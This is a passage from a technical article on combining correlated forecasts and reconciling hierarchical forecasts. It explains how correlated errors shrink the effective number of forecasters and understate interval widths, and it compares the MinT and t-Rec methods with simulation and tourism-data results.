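Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the effect as an equivalent number of independent sources. Setting the variance of the average equal to s²/n and solving for n gives

**n = k / [1 + (k − 1) r]**

Four forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.08 independent ones. As more forecasts are added, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even infinitely many such forecasts are worth only 1.11. The limit is 1.25 for the survey's growth forecasts and 1.7 for its inflation forecasts. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, find it surprising that another correlated expert usually adds so little.

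High correlations are common outside economics too. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters and 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. However, only the correlation between errors belongs in the formula, and it can differ from the correlation between opinions. For example, two forecasters who made no errors would still agree completely, because both would match the outcome.

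*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) derives both the combination weights and the spread of the consensus distribution from one covariance matrix. A decision maker with no prior opinion treats each expert's estimate as the true value plus an error, and assumes that the errors are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ. The consensus distribution is then also normal. Its mean is the combination of the estimates with full-covariance weights, and its variance is that combination's error variance, 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1).

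Winkler found the consensus "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". For four experts with error variances of 1, the consensus mean is the simple average whether the common correlation is 0, 0.5 or 0.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0.50 to 0.79 to 0.96. The decision maker has to judge these correlations, because experts who answer one question once leave no record of errors. Winkler also considered a probability distribution over possible covariance matrices, but one estimate from each expert is too little information to update it.

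Assuming independence can also overstate the uncertainty, since negative correlations make errors cancel. Merrick, van Dorp and Singh, in *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons*, report a possible example from a study of ferry safety in Washington State. Eight experienced ferry captains compared the risk of collision in 60 pairs of situations. For one pair, a model that treated the captains as independent gave a risk ratio of 5.6, with a 90% interval from 4.4 to 7.0. Allowing for correlations gave 4.5, with an interval from 4.0 to 5.0.

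The narrower interval deserves some caution. Merrick and colleagues had no outcomes to compare with the captains' answers, so they measured each captain's deviations from a model fitted to the whole group. These deviations tend to be negatively correlated, because some captains must be above the group's fit when others are below it. A mistake that all the captains shared would shift the fitted ratio but would not affect the correlations.

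### Totals

The same arithmetic applies when a forecaster adds up different series. Suppose a company forecasts sales in ten regions, each with an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. The error variance of the total is

10 × 1 + 90 × 0.3 = 37

Assuming independent errors would give a variance of 10. A 95% interval based on that variance would cover 69% of outcomes, the same share as for the four forecasts, because in both cases the true variance is 3.7 times the stated one.

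Correlations too small to notice can matter in a large hierarchy. If 100 stores each have an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.05, the total has an error variance of 595. Ignoring the correlations gives 100, and a nominal 95% interval based on that figure covers only 58% of outcomes. With four years of monthly errors, the estimate of any one correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so a forecaster who checked the pairs one at a time would be unlikely to find the problem.

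Shrinkage towards a diagonal matrix causes a milder form of this problem. Halving the ten regions' covariances reduces the calculated variance from 37 to 23.5 and the coverage to 88%. The amount of shrinkage that gives the best weights may therefore be too much for stating the uncertainty accurately.

In Li and colleagues' Australian data, ignoring covariances would have made some intervals too narrow and others too wide. The bottom-up forecast of total unemployment had an RMSE of 197, whereas uncorrelated errors would have implied 57. A 95% interval based on the lower figure would have covered 43% of outcomes if the errors were normal and averaged zero. For electricity, where errors partly cancelled, the interval would have been about 40% too wide.

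### Reconciled distributions

Probabilistic reconciliation makes whole distributions coherent, so that the forecast distribution puts no probability on a company total that differs from the sum of its regions. If the base forecasts' errors are jointly normal with covariance matrix W, the reconciled distribution is normal too. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (2023) gives its two parts, written here with P for the matrix that turns base forecasts into bottom-level ones:

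- mean: SPŷ
- covariance matrix: SPWP′S′

In MinT, W determines P, and therefore the adjustment, and is also used directly to calculate the spread. The earlier example of a company with two regions shows how these roles differ. The base error variances were 4, 1 and 2 for Total, A and B, and Total's error had a covariance of 1 with each region's. The next table shows the effect of leaving the covariances out of both the adjustment and the spread.

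| Series | Error variance with full covariances | Actual error variance, variances only | Stated error variance, variances only | Coverage of a stated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.67 | 2.69 | 1.71 | 88% |
| A | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 92% |
| B | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 93% |

For Total, variances-only reconciliation is only 1% less accurate than MinT with the true matrix, but its stated variance is 36% too small. A forecaster can calculate P from a diagonal matrix and then use a fuller estimate of W in SPWP′S′. The weights would stay stable, and the stated variance would account for the covariances.

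For longer horizons, forecasters often assume that the matrix for h periods ahead is a multiple of the one-step matrix. Under this assumption, the multiple does not affect the point forecasts, but it scales every variance in the reconciled distribution. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* warns that the multiple is hard to calculate and that the proportionality assumption may be too restrictive.

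### Treating the covariance matrix as uncertain

Even forecasters who use all the covariances usually treat the estimated covariance matrix as exact. With normal errors, MinT then never widens the prediction intervals, because the reconciled variance is never larger than the base variance. The width of the reconciled intervals also does not depend on the gap between the forecast of the total and the sum of the forecasts of its parts.

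Geisser (1965), in *A Bayes Approach for Combining Correlated Estimates*, studied a simpler version of this problem, with several correlated measurements of one fixed quantity, repeated n times, and an unknown covariance matrix. Starting from almost no prior information, Geisser obtained a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom for the quantity. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, especially when n is small. It is centred on the weighted average whose weights come from the full estimated covariance matrix, and it is wider when the measurements disagree more than their past variation would suggest.

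*Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, by Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues, brings this idea to hierarchies in a method called t-Rec. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a prior distribution for W. The method uses an inverse-Wishart distribution, which is a probability distribution over covariance matrices. Its centre is the shrunk covariance matrix of the errors from very simple forecasts, which repeat either the last value or the value from the same season a year before.
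2. Choose how strongly to trust the prior, by testing how well different strengths predict each past set of errors from the others.
3. Update the prior with the T past errors of the actual base forecasts. The average matrix is then a compromise between the prior centre and the sample matrix, with the sample counting for T observations.
4. Average the normal forecast distribution over all the matrices that remain plausible, and keep only the coherent outcomes. The result is a Student-t distribution with an exact formula.

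For a hierarchy with one total, the squared scale of t-Rec's predictive distribution is proportional to 1 + gap²/Q, where the gap is the difference between the total's base forecast and the sum of the parts' base forecasts, and Q measures how variable such gaps have been. An unusually large gap therefore widens the interval. In 10,000 simulations of a total and two parts, with 12 past observations, MinT's 95% intervals for the total were on average 10% narrower than the base forecasts' intervals, and t-Rec's were on average 2% wider than the base forecasts' intervals.

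Carrara and colleagues scored each simulated interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing the outcome. At the 95% level, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better, and the table gives them relative to those of the base forecasts.

| Past observations | MSE, MinT | MSE, t-Rec | 95% interval score, MinT | 95% interval score, t-Rec |
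|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 55 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With 20 or fewer observations, MinT reconciliation improved the point forecasts but gave worse intervals than no reconciliation. The advantage of t-Rec was smaller with 55 observations, when W was less uncertain.

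They also tested the methods on three sets of tourism data. The Swiss set has monthly overnight stays for 26 cantons and the country. The two Australian sets count domestic overnight trips in 76 regions and larger areas, one monthly with 105 series and one quarterly with 84. MinT used a shrunk covariance matrix throughout. The point forecasts were again about equally accurate, but on the Swiss data the 95% intervals covered 83% of outcomes with MinT and 88% with t-Rec. These are the Australian results:

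| Data | Past observations | Coverage, MinT | Coverage, t-Rec | Width relative to base, MinT | Width relative to base, t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 55 | 88% | 91% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Monthly | 110 | 91% | 93% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Quarterly | 25 | 86% | 91% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Quarterly | 40 | 87% | 92% | 0.96 | 1.13 |

Coverage improved everywhere but stayed below 95%. On the quarterly data, intervals 13% wider than the base forecasts' covered only 92% of outcomes, so the base intervals must have been too narrow. One likely cause is that Carrara and colleagues estimated the error variances from in-sample residuals, which are smaller than real forecast errors.

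It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from allowing for uncertainty about W. The prior's centre comes from very simple forecasts, whose errors are probably larger than those of the fitted models, and this alone would widen the intervals. In a separate comparison, the single most probable matrix replaced the range of plausible matrices, and the intervals became much too short. But the most probable matrix of an inverse-Wishart distribution is smaller than the average one. For the 27 Swiss series with 40 past observations, its variances are between 28% and 58% lower, depending on the strength of the prior. Using the average matrix as the fixed estimate would have been a fairer comparison.

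### Measuring the combined forecast's own errors

A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty of a combined forecast without the covariance matrix by averaging the combined forecast's past squared errors. For fixed weights w and complete records, this average equals w′Σ̂w, where Σ̂ is the matrix of average squares and products of the individual errors. The forecaster estimates only one number, but it includes every covariance with the correct weight, as well as any bias in the combined forecast.

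The precision of this estimate depends on the length of the record, not the number of forecasts. With 20 independent errors, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 16% of the true value. In the first example, an interval of ±1.96 estimated standard deviations would cover about 94% of outcomes, compared with 69% for an interval that assumes the forecasts' errors are independent of each other. Replacing 1.96 with 2.09, the Student-t value for 20 errors, makes the coverage exactly 95% if the errors are normal.

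The method also works for reconciled forecasts. The forecaster repeats the reconciliation at past dates, using only the data available then, and records the errors for each series. Carrara and colleagues cite work by Principato and others that combines reconciliation with conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from past errors without assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

Past errors understate the uncertainty of a combined forecast if the forecaster also used them to choose the weights. With four forecasts and full-covariance weights estimated from 20 periods, the average squared error over those periods is about 15% below the variance at the true best weights, while the expected squared error of the next forecast is 19% above that variance. The measured variance is therefore 28% too low. Only errors from forecasts made with weights fixed beforehand avoid this bias.

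Changes in the panel can also make the record misleading. Participants in the US survey stay for 15 quarters on average, so today's average forecast comes from different people than the average of ten years ago. This matters little when a shared shock causes most of the error. At a correlation of 0.8, going from 15 forecasters to 40 lowers the variance of the average by only 1%. It matters more for a company that replaces one of its three models, because the old combination's errors may be a poor guide to the new one's. If the company can run the new model on past data, it can rebuild the record.

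Past errors also cannot show a risk that has not yet occurred. Intervals based on errors from calm years are too narrow for a crisis, and so are intervals based on a covariance matrix estimated from the same years. Long horizons shorten the useful record, since ten years of monthly forecasts made a year ahead contain only about ten periods that do not overlap. When experts answer a question only once, as in Winkler's model, there are no past errors to measure, so the decision maker has to judge how strongly the experts' errors are related.
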